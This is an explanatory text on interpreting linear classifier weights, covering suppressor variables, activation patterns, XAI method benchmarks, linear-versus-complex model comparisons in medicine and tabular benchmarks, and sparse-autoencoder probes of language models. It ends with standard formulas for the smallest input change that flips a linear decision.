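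To check how stable the weights are, the analyst draws a new dataset of the same size from the training data, allowing cases to repeat, and refits the model. Repeating this perhaps 1,000 times (a bootstrap) gives a range for each weight. If the weight on late payments lies between 0.8 and 1.6 in 95 per cent of the refits, its odds ratio lies between 2.2 and 5.0. If the weight on recent applications runs from −0.1 to 0.9, even its sign is uncertain. *Intra-V1 functional networks and classification of observed stimuli*, a brain-imaging study, retrained a support vector machine 1,000 times this way, but drew whole participants instead of single recordings. A lender whose borrowers often have several loans should likewise draw borrowers instead of loans, since loans to the same person are not independent.

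Weights can mislead a reader even when they are stable across refits. *Interpretability of Multivariate Brain Maps in Linear Brain Decoding* (Kia, Vega Pons and colleagues, 2017) splits the interpretability of a set of weights into its reproducibility across refits and its representativeness, which is how close it comes to the true solution, measured by the cosine of the angle between them. If the true weights are proportional to (0, 1), then (0.1, 1.2) has a cosine of 0.997 and (2, 1) has a cosine of 0.45. The true weights are unknown in a real problem, so a bootstrap tests only reproducibility.

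### Correlated features

Suppose the lender's database contains late payments twice, under two names, and the classifier's weights on the pair must total 1.2. Every split gives the same decisions, whether the weights are 1.2 and 0, 0.6 and 0.6, or 5 and −3.8. A squared penalty favours the even split, because 0.6² + 0.6² is 0.72, while putting all the weight on one copy gives 1.2², or 1.44. An absolute-value penalty is the same for every split without a negative weight. If the split is even, a reader who ranks the weights will put debt ratio first, at 0.8, and conclude that late payments matter less.

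Nearly identical features cause a similar problem, except that random variation in the sample now determines how the weight is split between them. If two features have correlation r, the variance of each weight is roughly 1/(1 − r²) times what it would be without the correlation. The standard error is 1.7 times as large at r = 0.8 and 7 times as large at r = 0.99. Across bootstrap samples, the two weights move in opposite directions while their sum hardly changes. The reader should therefore add up the contributions of the correlated features and report them as a group.

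More data would stop the weights from swinging, but correlation between the features affects the weights even with unlimited data. The table below shows this for the two-feature example. The correlation is still 0.8 and the gap between the first feature's class averages is 1, while the gap for the second feature varies.

| Gap in the second feature | Weight on the first | Weight on the second | Accuracy of the second alone |
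|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.78 | −2.22 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | −0.83 | 59.9% |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 0 | 65.5% |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 69.1% |

With a gap of 1, the features are equally informative and share the weight. Either would get a weight of 1 if it were the only feature. With a gap of 0.8, the second feature could classify 65.5 per cent of cases correctly by itself, but it gets no weight because it adds nothing to the first. With a gap of 0.5, high values of the second feature are more common in class 1, but its weight is negative, so a reader who inferred the direction of the association from the sign of the weight would get it backwards.

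### Suppressor variables

With a gap of zero, the second feature is a suppressor variable. It carries no information about the class by itself, but it improves prediction by cancelling noise in the first feature. Within each class, when the second feature is one unit above its average, the first is expected to be 0.8 units above its own. The classifier therefore subtracts 0.8 times the second feature from the first, which is why the weights (2.78, −2.22) are in the ratio 1 to −0.8. This reduces the standard deviation of the noise from 1 to 0.6 and raises accuracy from 69.1 to 79.8 per cent.

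*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) describes a blood marker that reveals a disease. The disease is equally common in men and women, but the marker's normal level differs between them. A classifier that knows the patient's sex can subtract the normal level for that sex and diagnose more accurately. A doctor who sees the classifier's weight on sex may wrongly conclude that the disease is linked to sex.

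The same ambiguity affects audits for discrimination. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, point out that a hiring model may put weight on a protected trait either because the trait predicts job performance in the data or because the weight removes the trait's influence from another feature. Suppose men score 5 points higher than women on a selection test for reasons unrelated to the job. A weight on sex can subtract those 5 points, and an auditor who deleted it to make the model fairer would restore the men's advantage.

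A suppressor can have a larger weight than an informative feature. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with two measurement channels, in which the channel unrelated to the class has twice the weight of the other. Much of this difference comes from the units, because the suppressor varies far less than the informative channel. If both are measured in within-class standard deviations, the suppressor's weight is only 0.77 times the other, which is the size of the correlation between them. With one informative feature and one suppressor, the suppressor's weight on this scale is always the smaller of the two, but in a model with more features it can be the largest. If three informative features each contain the suppressor's noise in the proportion 0.8, and are otherwise independent within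 each class, the classifier has to subtract that noise once for each feature. The suppressor's weight is then 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 times that of each informative feature.

Weak correlations matter much less. If the correlation in the two-feature example were 0.2 instead of 0.8, the suppressor would get a fifth of the first feature's weight and would raise accuracy only from 69.1 to 69.5 per cent. It is unclear how often strong suppressors occur in real data, and Wilming and colleagues concede that the suppressors' effect is hard to estimate and probably differs between fields.

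### Multiplying by the covariance

Haufe and colleagues proposed a correction in 2013 for brain researchers, who often map a classifier's weights onto the brain and treat the highest ones as the site of a mental process. They warn that a surgeon who relied on such a map could cut the wrong tissue. Their remedy is to multiply the weights by the covariance matrix of the features, which turns the weights into what they call an activation pattern:

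a = Σx w / (variance of the score)

where Σx is the covariance matrix over all cases, with both classes pooled. The numerator is simply the covariance of each feature with the score. An analyst can therefore compute the score of every training case, measure how each feature varies with it, and divide by the score's variance.

In the two-feature example, pooling the classes raises the variance of the first feature from 1 to 1.25, because the class averages differ. The covariance between the features remains 0.8.

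- First feature: 1.25 × 2.78 − 0.8 × 2.22 = 1.69
- Second feature: 0.8 × 2.78 − 1 × 2.22 = 0

The pattern is proportional to (1, 0), so the suppressor's entry is zero. Dividing by the score's variance, 4.71, gives (0.36, 0). If one case scores a point higher than another, then on average its first feature is 0.36 higher and its second is no different.

A weight is the change in the score if one feature changes and the others stay the same. A pattern entry is the average difference in a feature between cases with higher and lower scores, with all the other features free to differ too. A refused applicant needs the weights to know which entry on the form to change, whereas a lender needs the pattern to know what its high-risk applicants are like.

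Suppose that debt ratio and recent credit applications have a correlation of 0.6 and that the other loan features are uncorrelated. Recent applications has the smallest of the four weights, 0.4, but its covariance with the score is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.88, which exceeds the 0.6 for years employed. A feature outside the model can also have a pattern entry. If the lender leaves out a protected trait that has a correlation of −0.5 with years employed and none with the other features, the trait has a weight of zero but a covariance of 0.3 with the score. An auditor who has records of the trait can use this covariance to detect an indirect dependence that the weights don't show. When standardised features are all uncorrelated, the pattern is proportional to the weights, so the reader can skip the calculation.

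Haufe and colleagues tested the correction on simulated data with 64 channels in an 8 × 8 grid. Each of 100 datasets had 1,000 measurements, made up of 10 per cent signal, 60 per cent of a distractor unrelated to the class, and 30 per cent random noise. They correlated each method's map of the channels with the true location of the signal. For the raw weights, the correlation was 0.44 when fitted without a penalty, 0.65 with an absolute-value penalty and 0.76 with a squared penalty. For the patterns, it was 0.96 to 0.99. All the raw maps had large weights in a corner that contained only the distractor, and these weights were so stable across the repetitions that they would have passed both a bootstrap and a significance test.

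The pattern also has weaknesses. For linear discriminant analysis, it is always proportional to the difference between the class averages, which anyone can calculate without fitting a classifier. An analyst might as well measure how each feature varies with the true label. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025), which extends the correction to non-linear models, uses the model's output instead of the label, because using the label would explain the task rather than the model.

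That choice has a drawback when the model is poor. In the two-feature example, naive Bayes gives the second feature a weight of zero, so the model's score still contains all the noise in the first feature. The second feature varies with that noise, so the pattern is proportional to (1, 0.64). The correction gives a nonzero value to a feature that has no relation to the class and no weight in the model. Haufe and colleagues therefore advise reading a pattern only alongside its classifier's accuracy.

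The correction also has practical difficulties. Kia and colleagues object that the covariance matrix is hard to estimate from the small samples common in brain imaging. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain*, which applies the correction to magnetic recordings of brain activity, uses only the size of each entry, on the grounds that class labels, penalties and correlations between sources can affect the sign. An auditor who has only the published weights cannot calculate a pattern.

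### Whether linear models are easy to interpret

Many tools for explaining complex models give each feature an importance score. Wilming and colleagues tested a range of these tools on linear classifiers, where it is possible to know in advance which features are related to the class. They generated 8 × 8 pixel images with a class signal in the upper-left and lower-left corners, a distractor in the upper-left and upper-right corners, and correlated noise throughout. The upper-right pixels were therefore suppressors, useless by themselves but helpful for removing the distractor from the upper left. At each of five signal strengths, they made 100 datasets of 1,000 images, trained logistic regressions on 800 images from each, and kept the other 200 for validation.

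Each tool's score was its AUC, here the chance that a random signal pixel gets a higher importance than a random pixel without signal. The classifiers were almost perfectly accurate when the signal was strongest.

- The activation pattern and three related methods approached a perfect AUC of 1.
- SHAP, which divides a prediction among the features by a rule from game theory, did moderately well, as did layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a neural network's output back to its inputs.
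- LIME, which fits a small linear model around a single case, levelled off at about 0.6. So did permutation importance, which shuffles one feature and measures the damage to the predictions.

Permutation importance and layer-wise relevance propagation even assigned more importance to the upper-right corner, which had no signal, than to the lower-left corner, which had only signal and noise.

The two-feature example shows why shuffling fails this test. Shuffling the second feature lowers accuracy from 79.8 to 65.2 per cent, which is worse than the 69.1 per cent from using the first feature alone, because the classifier now subtracts random numbers. The drop makes the second feature look important, although it has no relation to the class. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) proves that, in a similar two-feature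 problem, permutation importance assigns importance to the suppressor whenever the two features are correlated.

The ranking of the tools depends heavily on how the researchers define importance. They count a feature as important only if it is statistically related to the class, which is exactly the relation the pattern estimates. If they had asked which pixels change the classifier's output, the raw weights would have ranked first. The experiment still shows that when several popular tools highlight a feature, users cannot conclude, as many do, that the feature is related to the outcome.

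Wilming and colleagues go further and say that suppressors refute the "widely accepted notion" that linear models are easy to interpret, a notion they attribute to Rudin among others. In the 2026 paper, Haufe and colleagues extend this criticism to other simple models, including decision trees. They argue that nobody can interpret a model unambiguously without knowing how its training data arose. They acknowledge that a model with few features leaves less to investigate, though any remaining feature may still be a suppressor.

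The weight of −2.22 is still an exact description of the model. If the second feature rises by one unit and the first stays fixed, the score falls by 2.22 in every case. Wilming and colleagues accept this. They define the features that influence a linear model as those with non-zero weights, and they agree that a list of these features may help with debugging. But they object that correlated features don't change one at a time, so the second feature may rarely change while the first stays fixed.

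Haufe and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the first feature equals the class minus the second feature. The best model adds the two features, so its output always equals the class and has no statistical relation to the second feature. If some event in the world raises the second feature by 1, the first falls by 1 and the output stays the same. They ask what it could mean to say that this model "uses" the second feature.

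Weights are useful for auditing decisions because the classifier acts on the record, and people can change one entry in a record without changing the rest. If a clerk mistypes the second feature, or an applicant falsifies it, the score changes by exactly the amount the weight implies. Two applicants who differ only in their recorded sex will also get different scores if sex has a nonzero weight, whatever the reason for that weight. An auditor can therefore use the weights to answer questions about the rule, including every question about how to attack it, but not to justify claims about the people it sorts, such as "women are a worse risk."

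### What people do with visible weights

Even a correct reading of the weights is useful only if people act on it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four randomised experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a linear regression, which adds up weighted features as a linear classifier does but predicts an amount instead of a class. The model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and some participants saw its coefficients while others saw a black box. Everyone saw the same facts about each flat and, for nearly all flats, the same prediction, so differences in behaviour came from the presentation.

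For each flat, the participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. The last two flats were deliberately misleading. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so it greatly overvalued a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Flats with more bathrooms usually have more bedrooms too, so the coefficient probably reflected the value of both and was too high for a flat with many bathrooms but few bedrooms.

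| Comparison | Experiment 1 (1,250 people) | Experiment 2 (750 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing the model's output: two visible coefficients against the other versions | Better (t = 12.1) | Better (t = 10.4) |
| Guessing the model's output: eight visible coefficients against the other versions | Worse (t = 8.0) | Worse (t = 7.2) |
| Following the model on ordinary flats: two visible coefficients against the eight-feature black box | No significant difference (p = 0.5) | No significant difference (p = 0.63) |
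| Correcting the price of the three-bathroom flat: visible coefficients against black box | Worse (p = 0.003) | Worse (p < 0.001) |

A t value above about 2 or below about -2 is unlikely to be due to chance, and p is the probability of a difference at least that large if the presentation had no effect. The second experiment repeated the first with prices scaled down to typical American levels.

People who saw two coefficients could predict the model's output well, but people who saw eight did worse than people who saw none. Visible coefficients also made people less likely to correct the model's large mistake, even though the number that caused it was displayed. In the other test case, a real flat with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people who saw coefficients estimated the price less accurately than people with a black-box model, and every group with a model did worse than a comparison group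 without one. On ordinary flats the model helped, and people would have done better still by copying its predictions.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd layout. In their third experiment, participants estimated the price before seeing the model, and those with visible coefficients then corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some participants saw a note saying the flat was unusual, and for them visible coefficients were essentially no longer a disadvantage. Both results fit the explanation, though only the fourth experiment tested it directly.

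The evidence on catching errors is narrower than the number of participants suggests. The clearest result concerns a single invented flat with no true price. The participants were members of the public working through a dozen estimates. An auditor has more time, can calculate the output exactly, and is looking for faults. A loan officer glancing at a scorecard between appointments is closer to the participants.

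A shorter list of features may also help with some tasks but not others. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) tested importance scores for black-box models and measured how well people could tell which model was more accurate. It found no evidence that the number of features mattered (estimated effect 0.02, 95% interval −0.03 to 0.06).

A lender that shows its staff the weights could adopt both measures that helped in the flat experiments. Loan officers would record their own judgement before seeing the score, and the system would flag applicants whose combination of features is rare in the training data. To flag them, the lender needs the correlations between the features, which it has to keep anyway if anyone is to calculate a pattern.

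## Comparing a complex model with a linear baseline

A lender has little reason to keep a readable rule if a more complex model makes far fewer mistakes. To check, the lender has to fit both to the same data and compare their errors on new cases. The design of the comparison can determine the result, so the lender should choose the design before seeing any scores.

### How to run the comparison

Both models need the same features, training cases and held-out test cases. If only the complex model gets the applicant's bank transactions, any gain may come from the transactions and not from the complexity. *Application of machine learning for lung cancer survival prognostication* reviews 12 studies and rates three at high risk of bias. In all three, the machine-learning model and the logistic regression used different features.

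The same features can suit one model better than the other. In the earlier example, the youngest and oldest thirds of loan applicants default more often than the middle third. A logistic regression that gets age in years has an AUC of about 0.5. A decision tree, which sorts cases with a series of yes/no questions, can find the three groups by itself and reaches 0.59. A logistic regression with a yes/no feature for each age band also reaches 0.59, so the tree led only because age was poorly prepared for the baseline. The lender can avoid this problem by giving both models age in years and in bands.

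The models also need equal tuning effort. Most have settings that the analyst chooses, such as the strength of a penalty or the number of trees, and trying more settings gives a model more chances to score well by luck. Suppose an analyst tests 20 settings of a complex model on the same 500 cases, and each version has a true accuracy of 85 per cent. Each measured accuracy then has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. If the scores varied independently, the best of the 20 would average about 88 per cent, three points above an equally good linear model tested with only one setting. Scores on the same cases are correlated, so the real effect is smaller. The analyst should try the same number of settings for both models, choose between them on separate validation data, and use the test data once.

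The lender must also choose the metric in advance, or it could pick the one that favours its preferred model. AUC suits a lender that only ranks applicants, accuracy or cost suits one that acts on a cut-off, and calibration matters if it sets interest rates from the probabilities. A model can do well on one metric and badly on another. *The Ceiling Is in the Channel* (2026), a review of clinical prediction, reports that on two health surveys neural networks had competitive AUCs but made very poor yes/no decisions. If applicants may falsify their records, the lender should also compare the models' robust accuracy.

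Finally, the lender states the smallest gain in accuracy that would justify giving up the readable rule. With 10,000 applicants a year, one percentage point is 100 decisions. The lender has to judge whether 100 more correct decisions a year outweigh the loss of an easy audit, because no test can determine this.

### A worked case

Suppose the lender tests both models on 2,000 cases.

| | Complex model right | Complex model wrong |
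|---|---|---|
| **Linear model right** | 1,665 | 35 |
| **Linear model wrong** | 55 | 245 |

The linear model is right on 1,700 cases (85 per cent) and the complex model on 1,720 (86 per cent). Only the 90 cases where one is right and the other wrong carry information about the difference. The gain is (55 − 35)/2,000, or 1.0 percentage point, and its standard error is

√(55 + 35 − 20²/2,000) / 2,000 = 0.0047

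or 0.47 points. The 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 0.1 to 1.9 points. If the models were equally good, each of the 90 cases would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 55 to 35 would occur less than 5 per cent of the time. This is McNemar's test.

An analyst who had only the two accuracies would have to treat them as coming from separate samples, which would give a standard error of 1.1 points and an interval from −1.2 to 3.2. Pairing gives a much narrower interval because most cases are easy for both models or hard for both, and these cases cancel out in the difference between the accuracies.

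The conclusion still depends on the stated margin. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (Ebrahim, 2026) treats two models as equivalent if the whole interval lies within the margin, and one as better if the whole interval lies beyond it. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive. With a margin of 2 points, the lender's models are equivalent, so the lender keeps the linear one. With a margin of 1 point, the result is inconclusive, even though the gain is statistically significant. The lender can keep the linear model for now or collect more test cases. If the gain turned out to be 1.5 points and the models disagreed as often as before, the lender would need about 7,000 cases to raise the lower end of the interval to 1 point.

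The interval accounts only for the chance selection of test cases. A different training sample would have changed both models, so a careful lender repeats the comparison on several splits of the data.

### Rudin's argument

When the result is inconclusive, Rudin puts the burden of proof on the black box, a model that is too complicated to understand or that its owner keeps secret. She suggests a rule against deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A company that sold one anyway could be accused of false advertising.

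She argues that such models often exist. When the features are meaningful and well prepared, she says, complex and simple classifiers usually perform about equally. In her own work on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. The larger improvements came from reading the results, finding errors in the records and reprocessing the data, all of which are easier with a model that people can understand. She also doubts that an explanation can make up for a black box's opacity. If a simple explanatory model agrees with the black box in 90 per cent of cases, it is wrong about the other 10 per cent, and a user can't tell which cases those are.

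Rudin's theoretical reason is the "Rashomon set", the set of all models whose accuracy on a dataset is close to the best. When data is limited, many different models often fit it about equally well. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains a simple model. The two FasterRisk scorecards for breast lesions, which used different features and had almost the same AUC, are a small example of this variety. The argument gives a reason to search for a simple model but does not prove that one exists, and Rudin only suspects that large Rashomon sets are common.

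Another limit of the proposed rule is that it applies only when the readable model performs equally well, so it permits a black box that is one percentage point more accurate at detecting cancer. Rudin doesn't say how much accuracy is worth giving up for readability. She answers that she has never found a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box.

That claim is difficult to refute with a linear baseline, because Rudin counts many other models as interpretable. These include short lists of if-then rules and additive models, which give each feature its own curve instead of a single weight. When a linear classifier is less accurate than a black box, she can reply that a more accurate interpretable model exists. She cites a prize-winning additive model from a 2018 credit-scoring competition that matched the black boxes. She concedes that building an interpretable model takes more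 expertise and computing time, and that suppliers earn less from a model that anyone can copy.

### Clinical prediction

Medicine has the most evidence, because researchers often fit logistic regression and machine learning to the same patients. Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning*, collected 71 such studies from 2016 and 2017. They rated a comparison at low risk of bias only if it was clearly free of five faults:

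- unclear or biased validation
- automatic selection of features for only one of the models
- different treatment of continuous features, such as age
- different features
- a correction for rare outcomes in only one of the models.

The difference in AUC between machine learning and logistic regression is measured on the scale ln(AUC/(1 − AUC)), because an AUC cannot exceed 1. The last column below converts this difference into the AUC that machine learning would have if logistic regression had an AUC of 0.75.

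| Risk of bias | Comparisons | Average advantage of machine learning (95% interval) | AUC instead of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 145 | 0.00 (−0.18 to 0.18) | 0.75 (0.71 to 0.78) |
| High | 137 | 0.34 (0.20 to 0.47) | 0.81 (0.79 to 0.83) |

Machine learning had an advantage only where the comparison may have been unfair. This is good evidence that poor design exaggerates the gains, though the two groups of studies could differ in other ways. It is weaker evidence that the methods perform equally well. The interval for the fair comparisons includes an average gain of about three points of AUC, and the average includes single decision trees, which did worse than the other machine-learning methods. The median study had only 1,250 patients, which may be too few for a complex model to learn much. But only seven studies checked for curved relationships in their logistic regression, so many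 of the baselines may have been weaker than necessary.

Later studies mostly agree. *Machine Learning for Live-Birth Prediction After IVF/ICSI From Structured Clinical Data* (2026) describes an analysis of Britain's fertility register that excluded everything recorded after egg retrieval. In that analysis, a neural network had an AUC of 0.794 and logistic regression 0.791. The review traces the highest AUCs in its field to causes such as reporting results on the training data or using facts known only after treatment ended. In *Comparative Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Predicting Donor Kidney Discard* (2026), a combination of four models slightly outperformed logistic regression, but the difference was significant on only one measure.

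A small study can miss a real difference between two models. *Predictors of Six-Month Functional Outcome After Chronic Subdural Hematoma Surgery* reports an AUC of 0.881 for logistic regression and 0.885 for XGBoost, which builds many trees in sequence to correct one another's errors. With 78 patients, the study could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.031 or more, so the paper warns against concluding that the two models perform equally well.

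Some evidence favors complex models. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of risk prediction models for anastomotic leak* reports an average AUC of 0.846 for machine learning and 0.775 for regression on patients from outside the original studies. The machine-learning average came from only two studies, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.09). The models also came from different studies, which makes such averages unreliable. *The Ceiling Is in the Channel* gives typical AUCs of 0.78 to 0.80 for logistic regression and 0.83 to 0.87 for boosted trees, but notes that the diseases, features and samples varied along with the model. *Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy* reports a higher average for regression (0.83) than for machine learning (0.81) in predicting when stroke surgery will fail to help.

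Ebrahim compared tabular foundation models, the newest rivals to linear models, with a logistic regression that used a penalty to keep it stable when events are rare. Tabular foundation models are large neural networks pretrained on millions of simulated tables. They take a new dataset as a prompt and return predictions without any fitting. Ebrahim simulated patients so that each patient's true risk was known, preregistered the rules for judging the results, and measured how far each model's predictions were from the true risk.

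TabPFN-3.5 was equivalent to logistic regression in 44 of the 48 main scenarios and better in 4, although three-quarters of the scenarios departed from the straight-line relationship that logistic regression assumes. All four scenarios where it was better had 200 patients and an event rate of 3 per cent, or about six events. However, the equivalence margins were so wide that even perfect predictions counted as equivalent in 12 of the 48 scenarios. When Ebrahim drew 1,000 designs at random, the foundation models were better by more than the margin in 25 to 38 per cent of them and worse in none. An analyst who expects a small dataset or an unusual pattern of risk therefore has a reason to try a foundation model.

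### COMPAS and two features

The best-known comparison outside medicine concerns COMPAS, a proprietary reoffending score that, according to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, uses answers to 137 questions. In 2018, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid reported that a linear classifier with two features, age and number of previous convictions, was about as accurate as COMPAS on defendants from Broward County, Florida, and that untrained people did about as well. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* largely replicated the finding about people. Its participants were 64 per cent accurate, compared with 65 per cent for COMPAS and 68 per cent for the researchers' own logistic regression. Rudin's preferred model for the same county, which consists of three if-then rules about age, sex and past crimes, has error rates similar to those of COMPAS.

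These results count against COMPAS as a product, since courts pay for a secret score that a free, public rule can match. They are weaker evidence about the value of complexity. The researchers fitted their logistic regression to local data, whereas experts designed COMPAS for general use, so the baseline had an advantage. Rudin also notes that, according to its documentation, COMPAS would be interpretable if its owner published it, so the comparison may be between two simple models, one public and one secret.

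### Benchmarks on ordinary tables

The strongest evidence against linear models on structured data comes from *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark that runs many methods on the same 51 datasets. It ranks them by Elo, the rating system used in chess, treating each dataset as a match. The best linear entry, which was tuned and averaged over several fitted versions, had a rating of 919. The top entry, a neural network called RealMLP, had 1,569. *Test-Time Compute for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) gives the formula that turns ratings into a chance of winning:

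P = 1 / (1 + 10^((rival's rating − own rating)/400))

With a gap of 650 points, the linear model would beat RealMLP on about 2 per cent of datasets. A lack of tuning doesn't explain this, because even the tuned linear model would beat the boosted-tree program CatBoost with default settings (rated 1,432) on only about 5 per cent of datasets.

Elo ratings don't account for the margin of each win, so they can't be used to tell whether a model's losses are large enough to matter. *TabArena* also reports that the best method on each dataset had, on average, 30.6 per cent lower error than the linear model. For two-class problems, the error is 1 minus the AUC. A reduction of that size would raise an AUC of 0.80 to 0.86, which many lenders would pay for, but an AUC of 0.98 only to 0.986.

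Newer results still place linear models near the bottom. *TabAbax* (2026), a technical report on a foundation model, includes a leaderboard in which a tuned linear model wins 28.9 per cent of its comparisons and tuned CatBoost wins 55.7 per cent. In a separate leaderboard covering all 51 datasets and 99 methods, a foundation model called Kumo-Tabular wins 94.6 per cent.

These benchmarks and the clinical reviews measure somewhat different things, which may explain why they seem to disagree. Clinical outcomes depend heavily on facts that nobody recorded, and no model can recover those. A benchmark also fits every method automatically to a fixed table. Rudin rejects this kind of test because it leaves out the rounds of inspecting the model and correcting the data. She may be right that those rounds would bring simple models level with complex ones, but her evidence is a handful of projects,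 whereas *TabArena* covers 51 datasets. A lender with a large table and no time to prepare features by hand should expect a linear model to perform worse, and should measure the difference.

### Images and text

Linear classifiers do much worse on raw images, where Rudin accepts that deep learning has major advantages. A linear classifier gives each pixel a fixed weight, so it can't adjust when an object moves or changes brightness.

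Suppose a dataset contains each picture and its photographic negative, with pixel values measured from mid-grey so that the negative of x is −x. A linear classifier gives the two versions scores of w·x + b and −w·x + b, which average b. If b is zero or less, at least one picture in every class 1 pair scores zero or less, so the classifier wrongly assigns it to class 0. If b is above zero, the classifier wrongly assigns at least one picture in every class 0 pair to class 1. With equal numbers in each class, no linear classifier can exceed 75 per cent accuracy, although a person can read white letters on black as easily as black letters on white.

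Word order causes a similar problem. "Good, not bad" and "bad, not good" contain the same words, so a linear classifier that counts words must give them the same score. Adding pairs of neighbouring words as features lets the classifier distinguish the two phrases, but a vocabulary of 20,000 words has 400 million possible pairs.

For images, Rudin proposes a neural network that compares parts of a picture with parts of training pictures, such as the head of a particular species of bird, and then adds up the weighted similarities. She reports that these networks are about as accurate as the black-box models they are based on. The last step is a linear classifier with readable weights, but the network still computes the similarities, and nobody can check those by hand as a clerk can check a debt ratio.

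### Baselines in interpretability research

A linear classifier can do well on text if a neural network supplies the features. As a language model processes a sentence, it produces long lists of numbers called activations, and a small classifier trained on them, called a probe, can often detect what the text is about. The activations have no obvious meanings, so many researchers use a second network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to convert them into a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. They hope that each feature corresponds to a concept.

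In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reasoned that if sparse autoencoders (SAEs) find real concepts, probes built on them should do better when data is scarce or unreliable. They collected 113 two-class tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines, and ran the texts through the language model Gemma-2-9B. The baselines were logistic regression and four other standard methods, each with ten settings.

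Their test imitates a practitioner with a set of methods to choose from. For each task, the practitioner picks the method with the best AUC on validation data and records its AUC on test data. The researchers then add SAE probes to the set and repeat the process. Under normal conditions, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly.

The four difficult conditions gave similar results:

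- **Scarce data:** with between 2 and 1,024 training examples, adding SAE probes brought no meaningful improvement.
- **Unbalanced classes:** the same was true when one class made up anything from 5 to 95 per cent of the examples.
- **Wrong labels:** with up to half the training labels flipped, an SAE probe did no better than logistic regression in a direct comparison.
- **Changed inputs:** on eight tasks where the test texts differed from the training texts, for example in language, logistic regression did better overall.

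One SAE feature shows why the last test went badly. It detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English, but its AUC fell to 0.64 when the text was translated into French.

Bricken and colleagues had found a slight advantage for SAE probes, so Kantamneni and colleagues looked for the reason. Bricken and colleagues had used each SAE feature's highest value across the whole text, while most probes use only the activations at the last token (a word or part of a word). Kantamneni and colleagues repeated this on 60 of the tasks and found that the comparison depends heavily on the baseline.

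| SAE probe | Baseline | Tasks won by the SAE probe |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Whole text | Last token | 19.6% |
| Better of the two | Better of last token and whole text | 8.7% |

In the middle row, the SAE probe uses the whole text and the baseline does not, so some of the probe's wins come from the extra text. Bricken and colleagues had also given their baseline the whole text, but they did so by taking the highest value of each raw activation, which works poorly. Kantamneni and colleagues instead trained the baseline to learn how much weight to give each token, and the SAE's share of wins fell by more than half. A researcher who stopped at the middle row would have reported an advance. The same thing happens when a researcher tunes only the new method, or enters age into a logistic regression without dividing it into bands. The gain is real, but it comes from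 something other than the new method, and a stronger baseline would show it too.

Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, that Gallifant and colleagues also tested whole-text probes and found in favour of SAEs. The studies differ in their data and in how they selected features, so the choice of baseline may explain only part of the disagreement. Kantamneni and colleagues also found a case that favours SAEs. In a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or not, about a quarter of the labels seemed to be wrong. On the sentences with those labels, a single SAE feature was considerably more accurate than a logistic regression trained on the faulty labels.

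In a real language model, nobody knows the true concepts, so a poor SAE score could mean that the concepts aren't linear. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) rules out that explanation by generating artificial activations from 16,384 known features, each a linear direction. It scores the detection of each feature by F1, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases found. Accuracy would be misleading because a detector that never fires is 99 per cent accurate for a feature present in 1 per cent of cases, even though its F1 is zero. Logistic probes averaged an F1 of 0.974, and the best of five kinds of SAE reached about 0.88.

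This comparison is less even than the one by Kantamneni and colleagues. The logistic probes learned from labels that stated when each feature was present, while the SAEs trained without labels. The probes also covered the 4,096 most common features, whereas the researchers matched each SAE feature to the true feature it most resembled. The artificial data was also built to be linear, which suits a linear probe. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reply that SAEs rest on the same linear assumption, so this should be their best case too. The gap shows how much information about the features the activations contained and how much of it the SAEs missed. A researcher who already has labels for a concept should therefore start with logistic regression. One who wants to discover unlabelled concepts can't train a logistic probe, and may still find an SAE useful.

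## Calculating the smallest change that flips a decision

Anyone with the weights of a linear baseline can calculate exactly how small a change to a case would reverse the decision. This is usually not possible with more complex models, though they may be more accurate. An auditor can use the calculation to find the decisions that are easiest to reverse, though an attacker can also use it to reverse them.

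### The formula

Suppose an attacker adds a change δ to a case x. The new score is w·(x + δ) + b, which is the old score plus w·δ. To reverse the decision, w·δ has to cancel the old score, so the attacker wants a δ of size at most ε that makes w·δ as large as possible, with the opposite sign to the old score. The best δ depends on the norm used to measure its size.

- **L∞ (no feature may change by more than ε):** the attacker changes every feature by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. Each feature moves the score by ε times its absolute weight, so the total is ε times the L1 norm of the weights.
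- **L1 (the changes may add up to at most ε):** a unit of change moves the score most on the feature with the largest absolute weight, so the attacker spends the whole budget there. The total is ε times the L∞ norm of the weights.
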